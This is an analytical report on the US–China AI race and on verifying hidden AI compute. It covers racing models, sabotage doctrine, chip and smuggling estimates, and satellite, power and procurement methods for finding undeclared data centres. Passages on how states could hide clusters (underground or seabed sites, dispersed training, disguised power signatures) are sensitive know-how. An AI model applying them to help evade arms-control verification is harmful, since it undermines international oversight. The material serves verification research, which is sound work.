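In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would stop racing altogether. Their preprint is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically useful intellectual work. Each state can pause or race, and a state that wins the race has a 15 per cent risk of losing control of its AI. Each state's choice depends on who is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a loss of control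 would be.

The paper's formulas give two thresholds for two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty. Both states race if they think the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the thresholds, each prefers to match the other's choice. Doubling the technical uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

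Roussel and colleagues conjecture that more uncertainty about who is ahead would make a pause easier, as in the 2013 model, though they do not model this uncertainty. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.) But between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on whether each state believes that the other has paused. An analyst who always assumed that the rival had a hidden programme would keep the race going even if both states had stopped. Evidence that a rival has stopped can therefore make a race safer even when evidence of the rival's exact position would make it more dangerous.

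In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether ignorance or haste is the bigger problem. Kreps worries most about a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have, and thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because competing companies already cut corners on safety and security. The formal models partly support both views, and nobody has measured the quantities, such as decisiveness, needed to settle the question for AI.

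### Sabotage and preventive war

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may try to stop it by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat could prevent a bid for dominance through AI. If one state made an aggressive bid, its rivals would sabotage the project by spoiling training runs, hacking data centres or even bombing them. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

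The threat can work only if each state can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial work. A government that used worst-case inference might see such a bid in any data centre it could not inspect, and attack a project that did not exist. The threat also gives states a reason to hide their data centres. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists concealment among the ways to protect AI projects from attack. But better concealment will also raise rivals' worst-case estimates.

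Hendrycks and colleagues propose remedies, including openness about data centres and clear communication about how each side would escalate. Both would make mistakes less likely, but only if each state believes what the other shows it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the threat of attack is a reason not to race to superintelligence at all. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack it before it was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

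Katzke and Futerman reject the three ways to avoid this conclusion. Rivals might not understand what is at stake, but that contradicts the original assumption. Rivals might think they can win the race themselves, but then an American victory is far from certain. Or the project might stay secret, but they think its size would make that impossible. They are probably right about the largest projects, although outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites with tens of thousands of chips.

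They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. A false estimate does more harm in a trust dilemma because it can change whether a government races.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a government would start a war over a rival's AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over work that looks harmless.

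However, Rendall and colleagues do not rule out a war. The United States risked war with the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also think an AI race would increase the risk of war in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The historical evidence is inconclusive. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it. The United States invaded Iraq over suspected weapons in 2003, but Iraq was a much weaker country. After Israel attacked an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a larger programme in secret.

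### Whether an AI lead could undermine nuclear deterrence

Whether a country could carry out the disarming strike that Chinese researchers fear depends partly on cost. The attacker would need to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos before the other side could fire, and shoot down any missiles that survived. Writing for AI Frontiers, Govind Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented such a strike so far, and forecasts that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper.

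He compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses the spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the defender would win, and a country might risk striking first if it could stop the weakened retaliation. But this example assumes a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's price. A tenfold fall would only make it equal to the missile's.

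Even a tenfold fall in costs is hard to get from Pimpale's figures. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. For a tenfold cut, production would also have to become much cheaper, and part of production is physical work. Pimpale has some evidence that production costs could fall that much. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

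James Fearon, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI will make a first strike reliable, however much a state spends. The attacker could not test the whole operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Even a strike that destroyed 99 per cent of China's warheads would leave about six.

Fearon's technical argument is the stronger one for now, but Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A leader who thinks a rival will soon be able to disarm the country may act even if the rival never could. Pimpale expects states with that fear to build more missiles, rely more on launching at the first warning, and target the rival's chip supply or training runs. Launching on warning protects missiles from a surprise attack, but it leaves leaders less time to recognise a false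 alarm. The leading state would then see more missiles on higher alert and could mistake a defensive reaction for preparation to attack.

Pimpale also considers a treaty, but thinks the leading state would have little reason to sign one that helped only the state that was behind. If the leader cannot be sure it is ahead, or fears a mistaken launch, it has more to gain from an agreement than he suggests.

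### Other reasons for a build-up

Governments may build military AI for reasons that have little to do with bad estimates. Better intelligence would not resolve the dispute between the United States and China over Taiwan. Frenkel and colleagues also report that Russia and Ukraine are seeking any technological advantage in their war, and that several European countries are rearming while they doubt America's commitment to NATO.

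Companies also compete for customers and investors. An AI developer may release a model early because it fears losing business to a company in the same city. A defence start-up may build a factory before it has firm orders because it hopes to win them. Chinese and American officials could each mistake such decisions for part of a military plan.

Domestic politics can make an arms race worse. Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and that much of the lobbying for an American race comes from the technology industry. They compare this to earlier cases in which foreign threats were exaggerated by groups with inside information and something to gain. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which is hard to square with a belief that it is in a desperate race. But their argument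 is about superintelligence, so it does not show that China's military drones are unimportant or that the Pentagon was wrong about them.

If high estimates were the main cause of a build-up, the build-up should slow when the estimates fall. This seems to have happened with American bombers after the U-2 flights of 1956, but not with missiles. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States already had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four when it discovered in 1961 that it had overestimated the Soviet force, and it went on to build more than 1,000. Plans made while the estimates were high may explain some of those missiles, but the American government kept building for years after it knew it was ahead.

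## Limiting the estimate by chips, power and people

An analyst who cannot rule out a secret frontier model can still work out how large it could be. Training one takes chips, electricity and skilled people, and every state has a limited supply of each. The analyst adds up the chips a rival could have, judges how many it could divert to a secret project, and calculates the largest training run those chips would support. The result is an upper bound, which the true figure is very unlikely to exceed.

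An upper bound describes a worst case and doesn't show how likely the programme is. But it is more useful than saying "we cannot rule it out", which applies equally to a programme with one rack of servers and one with the world's largest data centre.

### How many chips China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up, in H100-equivalents, the AI chips that Chinese users had obtained or could rent by about the end of 2025.

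| Source of chips | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from about the sum of the four low ends to about the sum of the four high ends. It is probably too wide, because all four figures are unlikely to be at their high ends at once.

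An analyst looking for a military programme can probably leave out the chips abroad, because an army that won't send its data to a foreign company's servers has little reason to train a secret model in someone else's data centre. A front company could still train a general-purpose model there on ordinary text. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of communication delays, though one of its readers replied that the delays are no obstacle. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) reports that chip orders to South-East Asia, where many Chinese companies have subsidiaries, have surged, but that nobody knows how many chips those subsidiaries bought.

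Without the chips abroad, the central estimate is 1.8 million, and the high ends add up to 3 million. The same reader pointed to a speech in which a Chinese government official said the country had 1.59 million petaFLOP per second of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). An H100 performs about one petaFLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. If the official was counting 16-bit operations, that is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. This is close to the central estimate, but a government would presumably leave a secret cluster out of a speech.

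Legal imports are the easiest to count, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Chinese production is harder to count. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the American think tank IFP, reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million chip dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go into finished chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. An analyst who counted only what Chinese factories could make would have missed these dies.

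Many published figures for China are minimums. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its Chinese data cover only verified systems and are lower-bound estimates. The Chinese totals in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* leave out smuggled chips. Using either figure as a maximum would repeat the mistake American analysts made with Soviet uranium in the 1940s.

H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure because they compare chips only by their rated arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, counts as about 15 per cent of an H100, but it may run trained models better than an H100 because it has so much fast memory. The count therefore understates how well China can use models it already has. It may overstate how well China can train new ones, since nobody outside the country has established whether Chinese chips perform as their makers claim.

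### How many chips smugglers moved

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. The simulation modelled shell companies that re-export small orders, and front companies that run real cloud businesses abroad, buy in bulk and send some of the chips on to China.

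The researchers also found 132 online listings in China for controlled chips. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers chip smuggling through the end of 2025. A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so counting chips at either end should give about the same total.

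For the first count, Epoch AI added up the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and news investigations, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of that total. American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.

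Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that journalists and investigators had detected about 25 per cent of the smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). This count produced a median of 530,000.

For the second count, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold. It assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and that most sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who smuggled chips in without a dealer, which gave a median estimate of 700,000.

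Averaging the two sets of simulated results, with more weight on the first, gave a median of 660,000 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the high end, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

The detection rate accounts for much of that range, and it is the least certain input. Epoch AI based its 25 per cent figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The final range may also be too narrow. Averaging two estimates narrows the range if their errors are unrelated, but these two rely partly on the same news reports.

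Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, fairly close to the earlier CNAS figure. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 is also well within Epoch AI's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. A single new case can also change such estimates substantially, as when news of the Supermicro charges raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

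The 1.6 million figure is a better upper bound than the median, although the model gives about a 5 per cent chance that the number is higher. Both figures cover chips for the whole country, not only for military programmes. For example, one order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was for a maker of electrical appliances.

### From chips to a training run

The size of a training run in FLOP is:

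number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the training run achieves. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s, each with a theoretical speed of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s. At that rate, the 100,000 chips draw about 130 megawatts, or 140 with a tenth added for cooling and other overheads. That is slightly below the 150 to 200 megawatts that Teague and colleagues give for a site of this size.

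The table applies the same assumptions to other numbers of chips and compares the results with Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1 and with Berg and Ho's figures for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 3.

| H100s | FLOP in 100 days | Power, with overheads | Nearest known model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.4 MW | R1 (4 × 10^24) |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 14 MW | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 140 MW | Grok 3 (4 × 10^26) |
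| 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10^27 | 1,400 MW | About 9 times Grok 3 |

A government willing to train for longer needs fewer chips. About 27,000 H100s running for a year could do the same training run as 100,000 running for 100 days. But developers also need chips for experiments before the main run, and the table leaves those out. Berg and Ho think this preparation is part of the reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

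Suppose, for illustration, that the Chinese military could secretly divert 5 per cent of the chips inside China. That would be 90,000 chips using ChinaTalk's central estimates, or 150,000 using its high ones. In 100 days, those chips could support a training run of 3 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 3's, the largest known in mid-2025. The analyst still can't rule out a secret frontier model, but can say roughly how much compute it could have used.

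The 5 per cent is the weakest number in this calculation. Diverting half of the country's chips would be hard to hide, because Chinese companies would have far fewer left for their public models. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries and services, rather than to reach human-level general intelligence. If he is right, they have less reason to take chips from those industries for one huge secret model.

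ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate by Nick Corvino, based on the compute that Chinese models need for training and everyday use. It too came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If both figures were exact, no chips would be left for a secret programme. But the chip count alone could be off by a million or more, so the match cannot rule out a programme that uses 100,000 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from world production instead. The survey could not trace 4.5 million frontier chips to a particular company. They think further work could trace much of that total, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit may be too low for China. The 4.5 million chips include 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole. Epoch AI groups mainland Chinese purchases into a single category without naming the customers,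 so a secret programme could have some of those chips too.

For a cluster that large, electricity probably sets a tighter limit than chips do. A million H100s would draw about 1,400 megawatts, a quarter of New York City's average consumption. But the power limit weakens as chips improve. Berg and Ho assume that hardware becomes 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, so the same training run would need roughly half the power after two years.

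These counts also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter is doubling every nine months. An estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore a poor upper limit for the end of 2026.

The supply of people is harder to use as a limit on the estimate. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. The number critical to frontier work is probably in the hundreds. The researcher's "gut" estimate is that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its present speed if the best 500 people stopped working on them.

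This suggests that a secret laboratory would struggle to get ahead of the whole field without some of those people. It would need far fewer of them to repeat published work. Staff numbers are therefore better evidence against a secret laboratory leading the field than against one copying others' results.

### What could stay hidden under an agreement

Even if China and the United States agreed to declare their AI chips and let each other monitor them, some chips would probably stay hidden. Forecasters have tried to estimate how many.

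The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes such an agreement in Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026. The group estimates with 80 per cent confidence that a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The group assumes that the United States carries out its side competently.

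The MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and says plainly that nobody knows.

Both ranges are judgements. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the AI Futures range would be 20,000 to 280,000, which lies inside the MIRI researcher's range. But Plan A assumes a world total of about 200 million by the start of 2029. The same percentages would then mean 200,000 to 2.8 million, so a small hidden share can be a very large cluster.

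Whether the share or the number of hidden chips matters more depends on the danger. The share matters more if the fear is that a rival will secretly overtake everyone else, because the open projects would have perhaps a hundred times as much compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's calculation that a project with the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. (Astral Codex Ten's writer contributed some of the scenario's text.) The number matters more if the fear is a model that can break into power stations, because that model doesn't have to be the best in the world.

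The hidden stock would also shrink over time if monitoring kept new chips out of it, because chips wear out. The MIRI researcher knows of no good estimate of how long chips last.

### A supervised shadow project

A government that knows a rival could have hidden 100,000 chips still has to estimate what the rival could do with them. Today it can look at what companies achieve with similar resources. If an agreement halted frontier development, it would have no new public models to compare with, and its estimates of a hidden project would become less certain every year.

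One proposal is for international authorities to run a closely supervised shadow project. Its team would get only as many chips as a hidden project could plausibly have, and its progress would show roughly what the hidden team might have achieved. Companies do something similar when they hire hackers to attack their own networks.

The obvious objection is that the authorities would be building the thing they fear, and if the hidden project doesn't exist, they might create a dangerous system that nobody would otherwise have made. The MIRI researcher sometimes sees the proposal as asking the good side to "chase a ghost off of a cliff" and sometimes as a sensible security test. The researcher also points out that if international supervision were enough to make this work safe, there would be little need for the halt.

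The results would also be hard to interpret. The hidden team might have succeeded with a better method even if the shadow team failed, and a shadow team that succeeded might only have had better researchers. If the shadow team's methods leaked, they could help a stalled hidden project. And if one country ran the shadow project alone, its rival could reasonably mistake it for a secret programme.

The case for a shadow project is stronger when the feared system is small. A government could give a team an open-weight model and a few servers, then measure how well the team could adapt the model to attack a simulated network. This would directly estimate what a foreign cyber unit could do, without the government having to create a new frontier model.

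### Where the limit fails

Limits on training compute work best against a secret frontier model that a state trains from scratch at one site, and less well if the state spreads the training over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. The limit on total chips would still hold, but no single site would need a conspicuous amount of power. Baker and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which thousands of consumer devices train a model together. If that worked well, counting AI chips would miss the hardware.

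Better algorithms also weaken the limit. A secret training run the size of Grok 3's would probably produce a better model now than xAI got. Chip controls might not slow this progress much. The MIRI researcher cites early work which found that about two-thirds of the recent innovations it examined needed less computing power than 16 H100s to develop and test.

Experts also disagree about how much compute is dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare treaty proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the assumptions used here, a state would need about 290,000 H100s to reach the highest limit in 100 days but only about 290 to reach the lowest, and no count of China's chips is accurate enough to rule out 290 hidden ones.

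A state that distils a stronger model can also use a much smaller training run than the original developer needed. One that steals the weights needs no training run, but it still needs chips to use the model.

A small military model, such as one that recognises ships from a drone, may need too little compute for a national chip count to limit the estimate. An analyst would do better to ask how the rival could have gathered the pictures of ships to train it.

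The limit is least useful when an army runs a public model unchanged, because a company has already trained it. The PLA procurement records examined in Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* include requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek. These companies trained many of their models on American-designed chips, but a military unit needs only a few servers to run one, far fewer than any limit an analyst could calculate from China's chip supply.

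## Searching for undeclared sites without the rival's consent

An analyst can use a chip count to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be, but not where it is or whether it exists. An intelligence agency with no right to inspect has to look for it using national technical means, open records, informants and intercepted messages. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest using satellites as a first filter, because satellites can cover a whole country without anyone's permission. The agency can then use the other methods to check suspicious-looking sites.

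### Satellite and infrared images

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large data centre seen from above usually has a big, flat-roofed main hall, electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with large circular fans. Analysts can identify most of these in images at 50-centimetre resolution. A warehouse can have the same kind of roof, but it has lorries and loading areas around it instead of electrical equipment.

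Cooling equipment is the best clue at smaller sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. They cite a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. The classifier result comes from a single study, which did not test sites that someone was trying to hide.

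Images are better for following a known site than for finding a new one. The Federation of American Scientists notes that little changes at a finished data centre except the vehicles. But an image taken during construction may show the foundations, from which an analyst can estimate how many rows of racks will fit inside. Older images are easy to get, so an analyst who suspects a building can check images taken before the roof was built.

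Estimates from images are rough even at famous sites. At Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, a calculation based on the cooling equipment gave a capacity of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

Infrared images can show whether a site is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that data centres may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips run and need cooling constantly. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images taken from space, published one that shows activity at a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with details as small as 3.5 metres. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, so it is also an example of an innocent site that an analyst could mistake for an AI cluster.

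A state can hide a site from several of these sensors at once by putting it underwater or underground. Teague and colleagues conclude that ordinary photographs, radar and infrared would all probably miss a data centre running on the seabed. Its construction would be harder to hide, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables it would need. A site in a mine or an ordinary industrial building would not need these ships. Other sensors can detect underground digging, but they may not show whether it is for a data centre.

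### Electricity records and off-grid power

An AI data centre draws a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, while an office uses much less at night. But bitcoin mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories have the same flat pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Small sites are much harder to pick out, because a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much power as a mid-size commercial customer, and there are several million of those.

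The rival's electricity companies also won't hand over their records, so a foreign agency has to steal them or estimate the supply from power lines and substations. Such estimates can work fairly well. The Federation of American Scientists describes a new substation at Colossus that looked about as big as an existing one built for 150 megawatts. The local utility later said the new one would also supply 150 megawatts.

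A site can avoid the grid by generating its own power, but generators are often visible. xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines at Colossus, but local campaigners photographed 35 from an aircraft in spring 2025. A rival state would probably refuse permission for such a flight, but analysts can also count turbines in satellite images.

Detailed power measurements may show whether a data centre is training AI. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a method that looks for signs of training in five-minute samples and wrongly reports them in 1 per cent of samples from a site with no training. Most of the ways of disguising training that the paper tries don't defeat the method, and those that hamper it make training slower or less efficient. With one of these, the method detected the hardest group of runs in only 1 to 7 per cent of samples.

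Even a 7 per cent detection rate is enough if the measurements continue. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent site would cause about three alarms a day and this training run about 20. A run detected in only 2 per cent of samples would cause about six alarms a day. That could be chance on any one day, but after a week the run would have caused about 40 alarms, compared with about 20 for an innocent site, and chance would be an unlikely explanation if the samples are independent. If the detection rate is barely above the 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the search could take far longer than the training run.

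The patterns repeat about once a second, so hourly grid records would not show them. An agency would need fast measurements from the site's own power supply, which are hard to get without consent.

### Suppliers and money

A hidden data centre needs transformers, chillers and generators as well as chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for purchases of these components and the money that pays for them. For instance, an analyst might notice that a province has ordered far more large chillers than its known buildings need.

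Most buyers of this equipment are innocent. Hospitals buy chillers, factories buy transformers, and cloud companies buy all of it. A state can also spread its orders across many companies, as chip smugglers do, or let a civilian company buy more than it needs and pass on the rest. Suppliers' records are therefore more useful for checking a suspicious site than for finding one. If satellite images show a new "cold store" and its owner has bought equipment for a data centre, the two findings together are stronger evidence of a hidden site than either alone.

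### What the Chinese military asks companies to build

Procurement notices are unusual evidence because the military publishes them itself. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown's CSET examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the requests, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and mostly left robots, vehicles, satellites and chips for later reports.

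The PLA was looking for AI in every area of warfare the researchers examined. Many of its requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American space systems. Others were for software to help commanders make decisions, which the researchers link to the PLA's doubts about its own officers. One request described a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA also requested deepfakes and tools to predict political unrest.

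The PLA was surprisingly open in its requests about sensitive subjects, including offensive cyber operations. Probasco and colleagues think it was trying to reach commercial companies beyond its usual suppliers. Most budgets were fairly small, and contractors often had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers see many of these purchases as trials or prototypes, and suggest the PLA had low expectations for each one. They found no requests for major weapons.

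A request shows that someone in the PLA wanted a system. For the system to matter in a war, a company has to bid, win the contract and deliver something that works, and military units have to adopt it. Probasco and colleagues say that the requests do not show whether any of this happened. A military that asks for software to track submarines may be close to having it, or may be asking because its own engineers have failed to build it.

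Contract awards are a later stage of procurement. According to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*, an earlier CSET study found 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. They went to 1,560 organisations, 338 of which won more than once. Dividing 2,857 by 9,000 would not give a valid success rate, because the two collections may not cover the same purchases. An award also comes before delivery. The Decoder reports that, according to the CSET researchers, the PLA also lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI, such as recordings of the signals that different radars give off.

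The sample leaves out classified purchases, so it is weakest on the most secret work. Finding no request for a hidden frontier model in it is almost no evidence that none exists. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers withheld their references because the documents are sensitive, so the quotations are hard to check. If the PLA publishes fewer requests in future, that may only mean it has become more careful about what it posts.

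### Researchers, informants and intercepted messages

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to design and make advanced chips. An agency can track where they work and travel and what they publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed correctly that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

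AI researchers have more innocent reasons to stop publishing. Companies now keep much of their best work confidential, so a researcher who stops may have taken a job at one. A state can also tell its scientists to keep publishing on safe subjects. A team that adapts a public model for the army may not include anyone famous enough for a foreign agency to follow.

Informants can reveal what a building is for, which photographs seldom show. Defectors exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment of uranium. But informants can lie, as the one codenamed Curveball did about Iraq, or misunderstand the small part of a project they saw. Governments divide secret work so that few people know its purpose.

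Intercepted messages may contain orders, plans or test results, but encryption and isolated networks make interception harder. Executives may also exaggerate in private, so an agency can overestimate a programme from a genuine message. Innocent companies keep secrets too. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as warning that even a perfect analysis of an American data centre may not show who uses it, because the rental deals are sometimes secret.

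### Judging a search that finds nothing

When a search finds nothing, the analyst should first ask what size of programme it could have found. To take invented figures, a search might have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a site with 100,000 chips and a 5 per cent chance of detecting one with 1,000. Finding nothing would then be good evidence against the large site and almost none against the small one. Analysts who report only that they found no hidden programme leave out this difference.

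The detection probability also depends on coverage. Suppose analysts have good images of 60 per cent of the places where a site could be, and would recognise 90 per cent of the sites in those places. If a site is equally likely to be anywhere, the detection probability is 54 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's public survey had located data centres housing about 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a site's absence from the survey is weak evidence that it does not exist.

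The search also has to last long enough and happen at the right time. A year of images taken after construction has finished may be less useful than a few taken while the foundations were exposed.

Nuclear inspectors aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They can visit declared sites and measure what is there. Nobody has shown that searching for hidden AI sites from outside a country comes close to that chance of detection.

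Several methods together can find more hidden programmes than one, but only if they don't all miss the same ones. Suppose there are 100 hidden programmes and two methods that would each find 60. If the methods are independent, the second finds 60 per cent of the 40 that the first missed, which is 24, so together they find 84.

Now suppose that 25 of the programmes are underground, where neither method works. Each method still finds 60 programmes, all among the 75 above ground. Together the methods find 72 programmes, so they miss 28 instead of 16. Suppose also that the analyst started with a 20 per cent chance that a programme exists, and that neither method gives false alarms. Finding nothing would lower that chance to about 4 per cent if the methods are independent, and to about 7 per cent if both miss underground programmes.

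A third method of the same kind would find only two or three more programmes. A network of informants that detected just 30 per cent of programmes, whether above or below ground, would find about eight more. An agency with good satellites may therefore learn more from such a network than from another satellite.

A rival that knows the two original methods miss underground programmes will move its programmes underground. If all 100 move, neither method will find any, even though both have excellent records above ground.

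False alarms can overlap in the same way. A bitcoin mine is hot and uses power all day, so an infrared camera and an electricity meter could both flag it. If two methods were instead independent, and each wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 2,000 innocent buildings, an agency that investigated every building flagged by either method would check about 40 innocent ones. Investigating only those flagged by both would almost eliminate the false alarms, but the agency would then find 36 of the 100 hidden programmes instead of 84.

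### Whether a large project can stay secret

Some people think a large project would be difficult or impossible to hide because of its size. A site with 100,000 H100s would need roughly 130 to 200 megawatts, a lot of construction, and technicians to repair it every day. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding one would be difficult, and Katzke and Futerman think a national project to build superintelligence could not be hidden at all.

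*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more doubtful about finding secret data centres and recommends concentrating on the chips. The main reason for its doubts, and for those of Teague and colleagues, is that a state could hide a site's size in three ways.

The state could use an existing industrial site. xAI avoided building a new hall for Colossus by putting it in a former appliance factory. But the existing substation could supply only 8 megawatts, so xAI had to bring in turbines and wait for new substations, all of which were visible from above. The state would do better to use a factory that already draws 150 megawatts, but there are far fewer of those to search.

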